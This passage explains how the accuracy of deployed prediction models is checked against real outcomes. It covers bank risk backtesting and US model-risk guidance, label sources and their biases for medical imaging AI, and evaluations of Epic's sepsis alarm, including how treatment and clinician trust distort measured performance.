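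The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* (2023 version) requires banks to make this comparison for each of the past 250 trading days, about a year. If either figure is missing, the day counts as a breach, so a bank can't improve its score by losing data. Banks must also document and explain every breach.

The bank compares the limit with its actual profit or loss, and with what it would have made or lost if it had kept the previous evening's positions all day. The second result removes the effect of trades made during the day, which traders may have made because the model showed a high risk. The bank counts the breaches for each result and uses the larger total. It can calculate the second result because market prices exist whatever its traders do, while a refused loan has no repayment record.

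| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier for the capital requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber (formerly yellow) | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

A bank in the red zone therefore has a multiplier one-third higher than that of a bank in the green zone, and its supervisor may ban it from using the model.

### How a faulty model stays green

A correct model should have 2.5 breaches in 250 days on average. A model whose limit really covers only 98% of days should have five, but with numbers this small, luck can easily hide the difference. If the days are independent, the chance that the faulty model has four breaches or fewer is the sum, for k from 0 to 4, of

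C(250, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The sum is 0.439, so the faulty model lands in the green zone about 44% of the time. A correct model, meanwhile, has a 10.8% chance of leaving it.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* concludes that no single threshold can keep both errors low, flagging correct models and missing inaccurate ones. By its figures, if the amber zone started at seven breaches, only 1.4% of correct models would fall outside the green zone, but 76% of models with 98% coverage would stay in it. The committee therefore uses an amber zone, where the supervisor asks for more information and raises the capital requirement by less than in the red zone.

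The test is much better at detecting badly wrong models. A model that covers only 95% of days has a 0.5% chance of staying in the green zone. A longer record would also help. If the test ran over 1,000 days and flagged models with 15 or more breaches, it would wrongly flag a correct model about 8% of the time and miss a 98% model about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is about four years, and few models stay unchanged that long.

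Trading days are not independent, because breaches cluster when markets are turbulent. The count also ignores the size of the loss. If the limit is $10 million, losses of $11 million and $100 million each count as one breach. The bank's written explanations are more useful here than the count, since they can show what the model left out.

### What US supervisors ask for

US bank supervisors use the term "outcomes analysis" for comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC made it one of three core parts of model validation, in guidance known as SR 11-7. The other two were ongoing monitoring and a review of the model's design.

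On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still includes outcomes analysis in validation. A bank can do this analysis during development, during regular monitoring or as a separate exercise, such as testing the model against past results. If errors persistently exceed thresholds the bank has set, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

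The guidance's section on outcomes analysis sets no minimum frequency, sample size or accuracy. It lets the method depend on the available data, and does not mention outcomes that the bank can't observe because of its own decisions. A lender that tests its model only on people it lent to could plausibly argue that it is following the guidance.

The guidance is also voluntary. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance applies to credit scores built with ordinary machine learning, but excludes generative AI and AI agents.

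The OCC (2026) has since published "Super Intelligence", a framework for examiners who review how banks use AI. It covers credit decisions and AI agents, and has sections on performance monitoring and testing. Newsroom America reported on 4 November 2026 that the framework does not set new expectations for banks.

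## Medical imaging: reports, biopsies and samples as the answer

A hospital that uses AI to read scans can check nearly every reading within hours, because a radiologist usually reads the same scan and writes a report. But the report is only a second opinion. A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a piece of tissue, is much better evidence of whether a patient has cancer, though it may take weeks. If both the AI and the radiologist miss a tumour, the hospital may not find out for years.

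Most scan-reading AI uses machine learning trained on images that doctors have labelled. Many products are triage tools, which check for one urgent problem, such as bleeding in the brain, and move flagged scans to the top of the radiologist's list.

| Source of the answer | Usual delay | Who has one | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report | Hours | Nearly everyone scanned | Leaves out what the radiologist missed or didn't mention |
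| Another test, such as a heart ultrasound | Days | Patients whose doctors order it | The patient may have changed since the scan |
| Biopsy | Weeks | Mostly patients with a suspicious finding | No answer for patients who looked healthy |
| Cancer registry | Years | Everyone in the region it covers | Includes tumours that grew after the scan |

Doctors rarely biopsy patients whose scans looked normal, so biopsy results are selective labels, like loan repayments. To find missed tumours, the hospital has to look up the patients it cleared in a registry that records every cancer in the region, whoever diagnosed it.

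### What US mammography law collects

Breast screening in the United States already has a compulsory outcome check. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, FDA rules require every facility to follow up its positive mammograms and compare the radiologist's findings with the pathology results. The facility must analyse the results at least once a year, for each radiologist and for all of them together. Since September 2024, each facility has also had to calculate the share of positive mammograms that led to a cancer diagnosis, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, and the share of women called back for more tests.

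Sensitivity is not on that list. A facility must review a woman's earlier mammograms if it learns that she later had breast cancer, but it doesn't have to search for such cases. If a woman moves away or goes to another hospital, the audit may never include her missed cancer. The law was written to check radiologists rather than software, but a facility that logs its AI's outputs could score them against the same pathology results at little extra cost.

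### Waiting for the missed cancers in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial shows that searching for missed cancers can be useful. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported reading. The AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

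The trial's latest results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. In the AI group, screening found 338 cancers and missed 82 that were diagnosed in the interval, so its sensitivity, the share of these cancers found at screening, was 80.5%. In the standard group, screening found 262 and 93 were diagnosed in the interval, for a sensitivity of 73.8%. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

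The gain in sensitivity comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Interval cancers fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups was 0.65 to 1.18. The trial is good evidence that AI-supported reading was not much worse at preventing interval cancers, but doesn't establish that it was better. Some of the extra tumours may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without preventing interval cancers. Some interval cancers also grow so fast that no reader could have seen them at screening.

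The last women joined the trial in December 2022, about three years before these results came out. That delay is acceptable when deciding whether to use AI in a national screening programme, but it is far too long for detecting that last month's software update made the AI worse.

### Turning reports into labels

For quick checks, hospitals therefore use the radiologist's report as a surrogate label. Reports are free text, and having doctors reread thousands of them would be expensive. Older software extracted labels from reports using rules or simpler machine learning, with error rates of up to 10%, according to *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*. Language models can now be used for this instead.

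In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried this on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals. A commercial detector had flagged 1,469 of them for bleeding in the brain. The researchers gave nine language models the short conclusion of each report, along with instructions and examples, and asked each one whether the report described a bleed and, if so, which type. Eight of the models ran locally, which helps protect patients' privacy. The researchers labeled a scan positive when at least four of these eight found a bleed.

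Two radiologists then read 1,726 of the report conclusions, including every one where this vote disagreed with the detector. They could not decide what 236 of them meant. A conclusion of just "no change", for example, can't be interpreted without the previous report. On the other 1,490, the best open model caught 85% of the reported bleeds, and 78% of its positive labels were correct. It would probably do better on ordinary reports, because the sample consisted mainly of disagreements. The models often counted swelling and bruises on the scalp as bleeding inside the skull, because the instructions hadn't told them to ignore these.

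The detector's score also depended on which language models supplied the labels. Flanders and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On the same scans, the detector scored 0.52 against GPT-4o's labels and 0.57 against the majority vote of all nine models. The higher score shows only that the majority-vote labels agreed more with the detector. Flanders and colleagues treat it as a point in favour of using several models, but agreement with the detector is a poor reason to trust labels that are being used to test it.

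Even a perfect reading of the report can't recover what the radiologist left out. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) points out that radiologists often omit findings that are stable or unimportant to the patient's care. If an AI marks an old lung scar that the report doesn't mention, its correct finding will count as a false alarm against the report-based label.

Even so, this way of checking is spreading. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry, which Nirujan and colleagues include in their review, uses labels from reports at many sites. The FDA has hired Cognita Imaging to test, on a million exams, whether a "jury" of language models can judge radiology reports written by AI (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). This task is harder because a whole report can contain many errors of very different importance.

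### How accurate labels can make a good AI look bad

When a disease is rare, small labelling errors can greatly distort an AI's measured performance. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, of which 200 show a bleed. Its AI has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The labels are more accurate, with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and their errors are independent of the AI's.

| | Labelled positive | Of these, flagged by the AI | Labelled negative | Of these, flagged by the AI |
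|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 scans with a bleed | 190 | 171 | 10 | 9 |
| 9,800 scans without one | 196 | 9.8 | 9,604 | 480.2 |
| All 10,000 | 386 | 180.8 | 9,614 | 489.2 |

The hospital doesn't know which scans really show a bleed, so it sees only the bottom row. It calculates a sensitivity of 180.8 / 386, or about 47%, for an AI that catches 90% of bleeds. More than half of the "bleeds" in its records are mislabeled healthy patients. The AI correctly clears most of them, and the hospital counts each correct clearance as a miss.

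The AI's other scores barely change. Its apparent specificity is 94.9%, and its apparent precision is 27.0%, against a true value of 26.9%. Precision barely changes partly by luck, because the wrong labels add about as many correct alerts as they remove. A hospital that checked only precision would not notice the labeling errors.

Making the labels more sensitive hardly helps. Even if they caught every bleed, the apparent sensitivity would be only 48%, but increasing their specificity from 98% to 99.8% would raise it to 82%. For a rare disease, the hospital should therefore first find out how often its labels wrongly report disease.

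It could also ask radiologists to review the scans on which the AI and the label disagree, about 694 scans or 7% of the total. If the reviewers were always right, the corrected sensitivity would be 91%, very close to the true value. This works so well only because the example assumes independent errors. If the AI and the radiologist both tend to miss small bleeds near the skull, they will agree on those scans and nobody will review them.

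Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, described a safer version to Hall (2026), in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*. In it, language models compare every report with the AI's output, and radiologists then check some of both the agreements and the disagreements. Researchers can also use a small set of human labels to correct an estimate based on a model's labels.

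An earlier study from Emory University, in 2024, shows how hard such scores are to interpret. Researchers used a language model to label 8,966 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The commercial AI they were checking had a sensitivity of 80.3%, compared with 93% in the documents its maker filed with the FDA, according to AuntMinnie's *CMIMI*. *Beyond FDA Clearance* (2024), the study's abstract, reports that the labelling method made no errors about clots on 500 reports read by hand.

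The language model made no errors on the 500 reports checked, but it could still mislabel a few in every thousand. If a tenth of the patients had clots, the highest error rate consistent with that check would lower a true sensitivity of 93% to about 88%, so wrong labels probably don't explain the whole gap. But the check tested only whether the model's labels matched the radiologists' reports, not whether the reports were right. The AI's specificity was also higher than in the FDA documents, at 98% against 93.7%. A stricter alarm threshold or a different mix of patients could have produced both the lower sensitivity and the higher specificity.

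### When the radiologist has already seen the AI's answer

Labels can also make an AI look better than it is. Suppose the AI catches 180 of the same 200 bleeds, and the radiologists see its output before writing their reports. They report all 180, but find only ten of the 20 it missed because its negative results reassured them. If the hospital uses their reports as ground truth, it will calculate a sensitivity of 180 / 190, or 95%. If the radiologists miss all 20, the calculated sensitivity will be 100%.

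False alarms can disappear in the same way. If the radiologists accept one in ten of the AI's 490 false alarms, its apparent precision rises from 27% to 34%. These patients may get treatment they don't need, while the AI appears to improve in the records. A hospital may well have both random labelling errors, which lower the AI's score, and radiologists' trust in the AI, which raises it. The score could even end up close to the truth by accident.

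Flanders and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own study, where radiologists could see the detector's results as they dictated their reports. But radiologists do not always follow the AI. In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (2025), Rohren and colleagues had reviewers check 200 head scans that another detector had flagged. The radiologists who first read those scans with the AI's help had missed about one in 16 of the confirmed bleeds (a sensitivity of 93.6%), even though the AI had flagged the scans. Because the reviewers looked only at flagged scans, the study can't measure how many bleeds the detector missed.

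The best way to avoid this bias is to run the AI in silent mode, where it logs an output for every scan but no clinician sees it. The reports are then independent of the AI, but only until the hospital starts using the system. After that, the hospital could pay a second radiologist to read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's output. Hiding the output from the first radiologist on random scans would be cheaper, but hard to justify for an AI that finds bleeds people miss.

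### PACS-AI: good logs and few ratings

Six Canadian hospitals and research centres have installed PACS-AI, an open-source platform for running imaging AI. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, September 2026), a report by the platform's developers and users, describes logs that are close to what is needed to compare the AI's outputs with real outcomes. For every run, the platform stores the input, the output, the time, the model version and what the clinician did with the result. Each model must run in silent mode before clinicians see its outputs.

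The platform also records the runs that fail. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 jobs failed in June and July 2026, all because the files contained no images of the type the model needed. Flanders and colleagues had no count of the scans that their detector failed to process. Without that count, a hospital can't calculate coverage, and patients whose scans the AI never read are left out of its score unnoticed.

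One of the Montreal models, CathEF, estimates how well the heart pumps from X-ray video of its arteries. Researchers compared its estimates with heart ultrasounds taken within seven days in 207 patients. Its AUC, the ranking measure used for loan models, was 0.84 for detecting reduced pumping and 0.90 for more severe cases. It did worse when the ultrasound came more than two days after the X-ray, probably because the patients had acute heart disease and their hearts had changed in the meantime. For an AI like this, waiting longer for the ultrasound makes the label less accurate.

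Clinicians' opinions were harder to get than logs. Over 13 weeks, clinicians rated only 14.9% of the reports that the models returned. Of the 638 ratings, 78.1% were positive, and 41 of the 140 negative ones said the model had missed something important. These figures imply about 4,280 reports in all, so the true approval rate could be anywhere from 12% to 97%, depending on what clinicians would have thought of the unrated ones. Even a complete set of ratings would only record opinions about the output. Kadoury and colleagues warn against treating agreement as accuracy, because clinicians are more likely to review cases that the AI flagged or that they disagreed with.

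They also found that the same model could give different results with different versions of a standard software library. They now include ten test exams with each model so that a hospital can confirm its copy reproduces the original predictions. This check takes very little work and needs no outcome data, but it can catch an installation error before the model is used on any patient.

### PRECISE-AI: a government attempt to automate the check

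In 2024, the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) launched PRECISE-AI, a four-year programme that funds research to automate the whole process. Under the plan described at the launch, software will work out each patient's most likely diagnosis from the available evidence, compare the AI's outputs with that diagnosis, find the cause of any decline in performance and correct the AI. A separate team will check the results.

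The programme avoids the hardest cases by concentrating on tools whose diagnosis or prediction "is later validated by another test or clinical action", in the words of the call for proposals quoted by OrangeSlices AI. Teams must begin with two medical uses, each at three sites, and later add two more, each at five. ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI Frequently Asked Questions* allows two outpatient clinics in the same hospital system to count as separate sites. Such clinics may well share scanners, software and reporting habits, so success at three of them would be weak evidence that a method works elsewhere.

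ARPA-H also prefers labels based on data from soon after the scan, so that monitoring can be quick. Early labels are sensible for detecting a sudden fault. But a team that scored a breast-screening AI only on early biopsies would never learn about interval cancers, so the AI's measured performance could stay stable while it missed more of them.

The plan to let software correct an AI without human oversight is riskier. If radiologists have been following the AI's answers, labels taken from their reports will repeat some of its mistakes, and retraining the model on those labels may reinforce them. FDA rules offer some protection, because makers of AI sold for clinical use can make such updates only under a plan the agency has cleared in advance.

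ARPA-H told applicants to assume a July 2025 start. In January 2026, its *PRECISE-AI* page listed the call for proposals as closed but named no chosen teams and gave no results. ARPA-H also claims there that no clinical AI models are regularly tested for accuracy while in use. That claim was too strong even then, though such tests are certainly rare. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, now recommends ways for hospitals to monitor these devices and describes an audit of AI for detecting collapsed lungs.

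### Regrading one patient in a hundred in India

Getting a careful answer for only a small random sample takes less work. Google's AI for diabetic eye disease looks for damage in a photograph of the back of the eye. The disease harms the retina and can cause blindness, but treatment can often prevent this if doctors find it early. The AI had screened about 600,000 patients in India when researchers checked roughly 1% of them.

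In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Brant and colleagues randomly sampled 4,537 patients from those screened at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023. Ophthalmologists in the United States regraded the retinal photographs and settled their disagreements. The photographs were clear enough to grade for 3,941 patients. For the most severe disease, the AI's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%.

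This small sample is useful because it was selected at random. The researchers regraded people the AI had cleared as well as people it had flagged, so they could estimate sensitivity without following up all 600,000 or waiting to see who went blind. The AI's precision for severe disease was only about 51%, but a false alarm usually leads to an eye examination, which is much less harmful than missing the disease.

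The sample was large but contained only 146 patients with severe disease, so the 95% range for sensitivity runs from 92.6% to 99.2%. These cases were spread over 55 months, fewer than three a month, so a fault that lasted a few weeks would almost certainly have gone unnoticed. The accuracy figures exclude the 13% of patients whose photographs were too poor to grade. These patients may differ from the others, since cataracts, for example, can blur the picture.

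The regraded photograph is still a substitute for a full eye examination. If it doesn't show the damaged part of the retina, the AI and the ophthalmologists will both miss the damage. Expert panels can also disagree. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), which tested an AI agent that sorts patients' home health readings by urgency, the clinicians were unanimous on only 42.8% of the samples. According to the paper, an AI can be marked down for a correct answer when most of the panel is wrong. Ophthalmologists probably agree more often about severe eye disease, but settling their disagreements doesn't prove that the final answer is correct.

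### Getting more from a few labels

Sampling works less well for rarer conditions. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its AI's sensitivity has fallen from a known 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. By a standard approximation, the number of true cases it needs is

n = ((1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1)² ≈ 69.

If 2% of patients have the disease, a random sample would need about 3,450 scans to contain 69 cases. An expert taking two minutes per scan would need 115 hours to read them all.

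Dolin and colleagues propose treating the problem as a series of statistical tests, so that hospitals spend labels only where they are needed. The hospital first tests whether its patients or data have changed. If they have, it tests whether the AI has become worse by more than an acceptable amount, τ:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

Here M₀ is the AI's performance before it went into use and M₁ is its performance now. The hospital keeps to H₀, the assumption that any decline is within the acceptable limit τ, unless there is strong evidence against it. Doctors have to choose τ because statistics can't determine how many extra missed bleeds are tolerable. If the AI fails the test, the hospital looks for the most affected patient groups and collects more labels from them.

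Setting τ in advance keeps a hospital with a lot of data from retraining its AI over a trivial decline, and makes the risk of a false alarm explicit. But the savings depend on the first step. A test of the inputs alone needs no labels but, like Solozobov's checks on card fraud, will miss a change in how the same image relates to disease. Dolin and colleagues also include a test for this change, but it needs labels. They present the shortage of labels as an open research problem, and they offer a framework more than a finished tool.

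A hospital can also choose more carefully which scans to label. In the earlier example, the AI flagged 670 of 10,000 scans and cleared 9,330. Experts could review every flagged scan and a random tenth of the cleared ones, about 1,600 in total. They would find the 180 bleeds the AI caught and, on average, two of the 20 it missed. Each missed bleed in the sample represents ten, so the estimated sensitivity is 180 / (180 + 20), or 90%. With only two missed bleeds in the sample, this estimate is imprecise, and the Wilson interval for missed bleeds gives a sensitivity between 71% and 97%.

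Reviewing the scans that the AI narrowly cleared would probably find more of its misses for the same effort. A second AI could help choose them. Carey's *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* describes a Stanford model that looks for findings that commercial products have missed, without needing the radiologist's report. Such methods are useful for finding faults to repair, but they can overlook bleeds that both AIs confidently miss, so the hospital still needs to check some cleared scans chosen at random. If experts checked 500 of those and found no bleeds, there could still be about 50 bleeds in every 8,300 similar unchecked scans.

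## Sepsis alarms: when treatment changes the outcome

A sepsis alarm is meant to change what happens to the patient. If doctors respond quickly enough, the patient may never develop the condition the alarm predicted, and the hospital's records will then show a false alarm. An AI that reads brain scans doesn't have this problem, because its reading can't change whether the patient's brain was bleeding at the time of the scan.

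Sepsis is a severe, organ-damaging inflammatory response to infection. It affects 1.7 million US adults a year, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Common symptoms such as fever and a fast heart rate can resemble those of other conditions. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that looks for warning signs in patients' records. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which also supplies the record-keeping software. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. The alert is a prediction that the patient will meet some definition of sepsis later in the stay.

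### Who had sepsis, and when it began

Hospitals have three main ways to decide afterwards who had sepsis. Billing codes are the cheapest because the hospital needs them anyway, but departments and hospitals bill differently, as Karandeep Singh points out in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Software can instead apply clinical criteria to test results, vital signs and doctors' orders. Doctors can also read the patient's whole record, which researchers usually treat as the most reliable method. At ten minutes a record, reading the records of all 198,494 hospital visits in one recent study would have taken about 33,000 hours.

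Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) reported that study in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They evaluated the second version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham hospitals in the north-eastern United States, using three sets of clinical criteria for sepsis. They read 35 records by hand to check that their software applied the criteria correctly. AUC is the same ranking measure used for loans and scans.

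| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | Median onset after arrival | AUC | Precision at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The scores were the same in every row. SEP-1 gives the best ranking, but Sepsis-3 gives the best precision, partly because more than twice as many patients meet that definition, so an alert is more likely to be right. Epic also trained this version to predict Sepsis-3. As with the flood warnings, a hospital should choose its definition before it sees the results.

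Clinical criteria also depend on what doctors do. Under Sepsis-3, a patient must have worsening organ function around the time of a suspected infection, and the software infers suspicion from an order for a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treats will not count as a case, much as a refused loan applicant has no repayment record. If the alarm prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders can help the patient meet the criteria, and the alarm is then counted as correct.

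The recorded onset can also be too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave descriptions based on eight real cases to 153 clinicians. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alarm that went off three hours before the recorded onset would count as early, even though most of these clinicians would already have wanted to treat the patient.

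### Epic's first model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The company had identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that this trained the model to predict the sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the moment they recognised it. The model also used antibiotics as an input.

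Singh, Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, defined sepsis by clinical criteria as well as diagnostic codes and found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model gave alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Its precision was 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

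Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues then tested whether the model detected sepsis before doctors did, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They evaluated the model three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. For the strictest test, they discarded every score the model gave after the first sign that staff suspected sepsis: an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood during sepsis.

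| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria, so most of the model's apparent skill came from periods when its predictions could give staff little new information.

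Copying doctors explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Any model has less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The scoring method may also have contributed, because it used each patient's highest score. A patient who never needed treatment had the whole stay to reach a high score, while a patient with sepsis might have had only a few hours. The study is still strong evidence that this version gave doctors at Michigan almost no useful early warning.

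### What Epic changed

Epic's second version, released in 2022, uses a large set of decision trees, a more flexible kind of machine learning. It predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3 rather than by billing codes, and each hospital system can train it on its own patients. It was in use at 731 hospitals by August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

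The evaluation of the new version covered 227,091 visits to four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, the new version's precision was 13% to 26%, roughly double the old version's. Those thresholds ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital can't safely use another hospital's threshold.

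The 60% figure leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and it excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria during that time. At Michigan, this exclusion removed 30% of sepsis cases. If the model gave no usable warning for any of them, its sensitivity there was closer to 42%.

Precision also depends on whether an evaluator counts patients or scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that many earlier studies counted only patients. At Emory, 25% of the patients who reached the threshold developed sepsis at some point in their stay. Wong and colleagues counted each high score separately and found that 4% were followed by sepsis within four hours. The patient-level figure is useful for deciding whom to put on a watchlist, while the score-level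 figure is closer to what a nurse experiences when every high score triggers an alert.

The new version does much better than the old one before doctors act. When Wong and colleagues discarded scores after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues report no significant decline before treatment. That fits their results for antibiotics and cultures, but the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. This drop deserves more attention than Dutta and colleagues give it, because lactate was the most common first sign that staff suspected sepsis in Kamran and colleagues' data.

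Even an order is only a rough sign of when suspicion began. A worried nurse may check a patient's blood pressure more often before anyone orders a test, and the model can use those extra readings. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models with only administrative data and records of staff activity, and no test results, vital signs or notes, did nearly as well as published models using full records.

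### When a working alarm looks inaccurate

Suppose an alarm flags 1,000 patients, of whom 400 would develop sepsis without extra treatment. Its true precision is 40%. Doctors treat all 1,000, and the treatment prevents half of the cases. The hospital then records 200 cases and calculates a precision of 20%.

In general, if p is the true precision, f the share of the would-be cases who get extra treatment because of the alert, and e the share of those cases that the treatment prevents,

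measured precision = p × (1 − f × e).

With f = 1 and e = 0.5, the result is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. A treatment that always worked would reduce it to zero. Measured sensitivity also falls. If another 100 patients develop sepsis without an alert, the alarm's true sensitivity is 400 of 500 cases, or 80%, but its measured sensitivity is 200 of 300, or 67%.

A model that had become less accurate could produce the same records. If the hospital mistook the alarm's success for failure, it might switch the alarm off or retrain the model on the new data, in which patients with these warning signs seem to have only a 20% risk. The retrained model would give these patients lower scores, so fewer would get early treatment and more would develop sepsis.

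Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect using a published model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. They changed some outcomes from bad to good, as if doctors had responded to the alerts and the treatment had worked. As responses and successful treatments became more common in the simulation, the measured AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, far worse than guessing, although the model had not changed.

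A sepsis alarm can also add cases to the labels. Suppose that 60 of the 600 flagged patients who would not have developed sepsis have failing organs for some other reason. The alert prompts doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for them, so they meet the Sepsis-3 definition and are counted as cases. The measured precision is now 260 out of 1,000, or 26%, and that figure doesn't show how many cases the alarm prevented or added.

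Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such added labels may have inflated their results, but note that recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version went live. This is only partly reassuring, because the old version had already been sending alerts at all four systems, and any cases the alerts prevented could offset the cases they added.

### When a harmful model looks accurate

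A prediction can also come true because people acted on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients likely to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

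Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. In the slow-growing group, 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 50 survive with it and 30 without it. When everyone got radiotherapy, the model's AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy, 20 more patients in the fast-growing group die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.70. The model ranks patients better because the group it predicted would do badly now does even worse.

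The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to scores for small cell lung cancer that are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. A sepsis alarm carries less of this risk, since a high score leads to more care.

They also prove that a model can't have improved treatment decisions if it was well calibrated, with predicted risks matching actual ones, both before and after its launch. Either nobody's treatment changed, or the changes made no difference to the patients' outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, the model would still predict 50% survival for fast-growing tumours when only 30% of those patients survived. The successful sepsis alarm would be miscalibrated too, with a predicted risk of 40% and an observed rate of 20%. Patients did worse than predicted in the first case and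 better in the second, so the direction of the error can suggest whether a model did harm or good, although a change in the kind of patients admitted could cause either error.

The same paper works out when a change in AUC means benefit or harm. Suppose a hospital starts using a model to treat only high-risk patients. A falling AUC then means the model helped if the hospital used to treat nobody, and did harm if it used to treat everybody. These rules assume a single yes-or-no patient feature and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. Neither assumption fits sepsis care, where doctors were already treating many patients on their own judgement.

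### Running the model silently first

As with scans, a hospital can avoid the feedback effect by first running the model in silent mode. Dutta and colleagues did this for every adult patient from March to August 2024. At a balanced threshold, the model flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. Because no one could react to the scores, the alarm didn't prevent any cases or create any labels.

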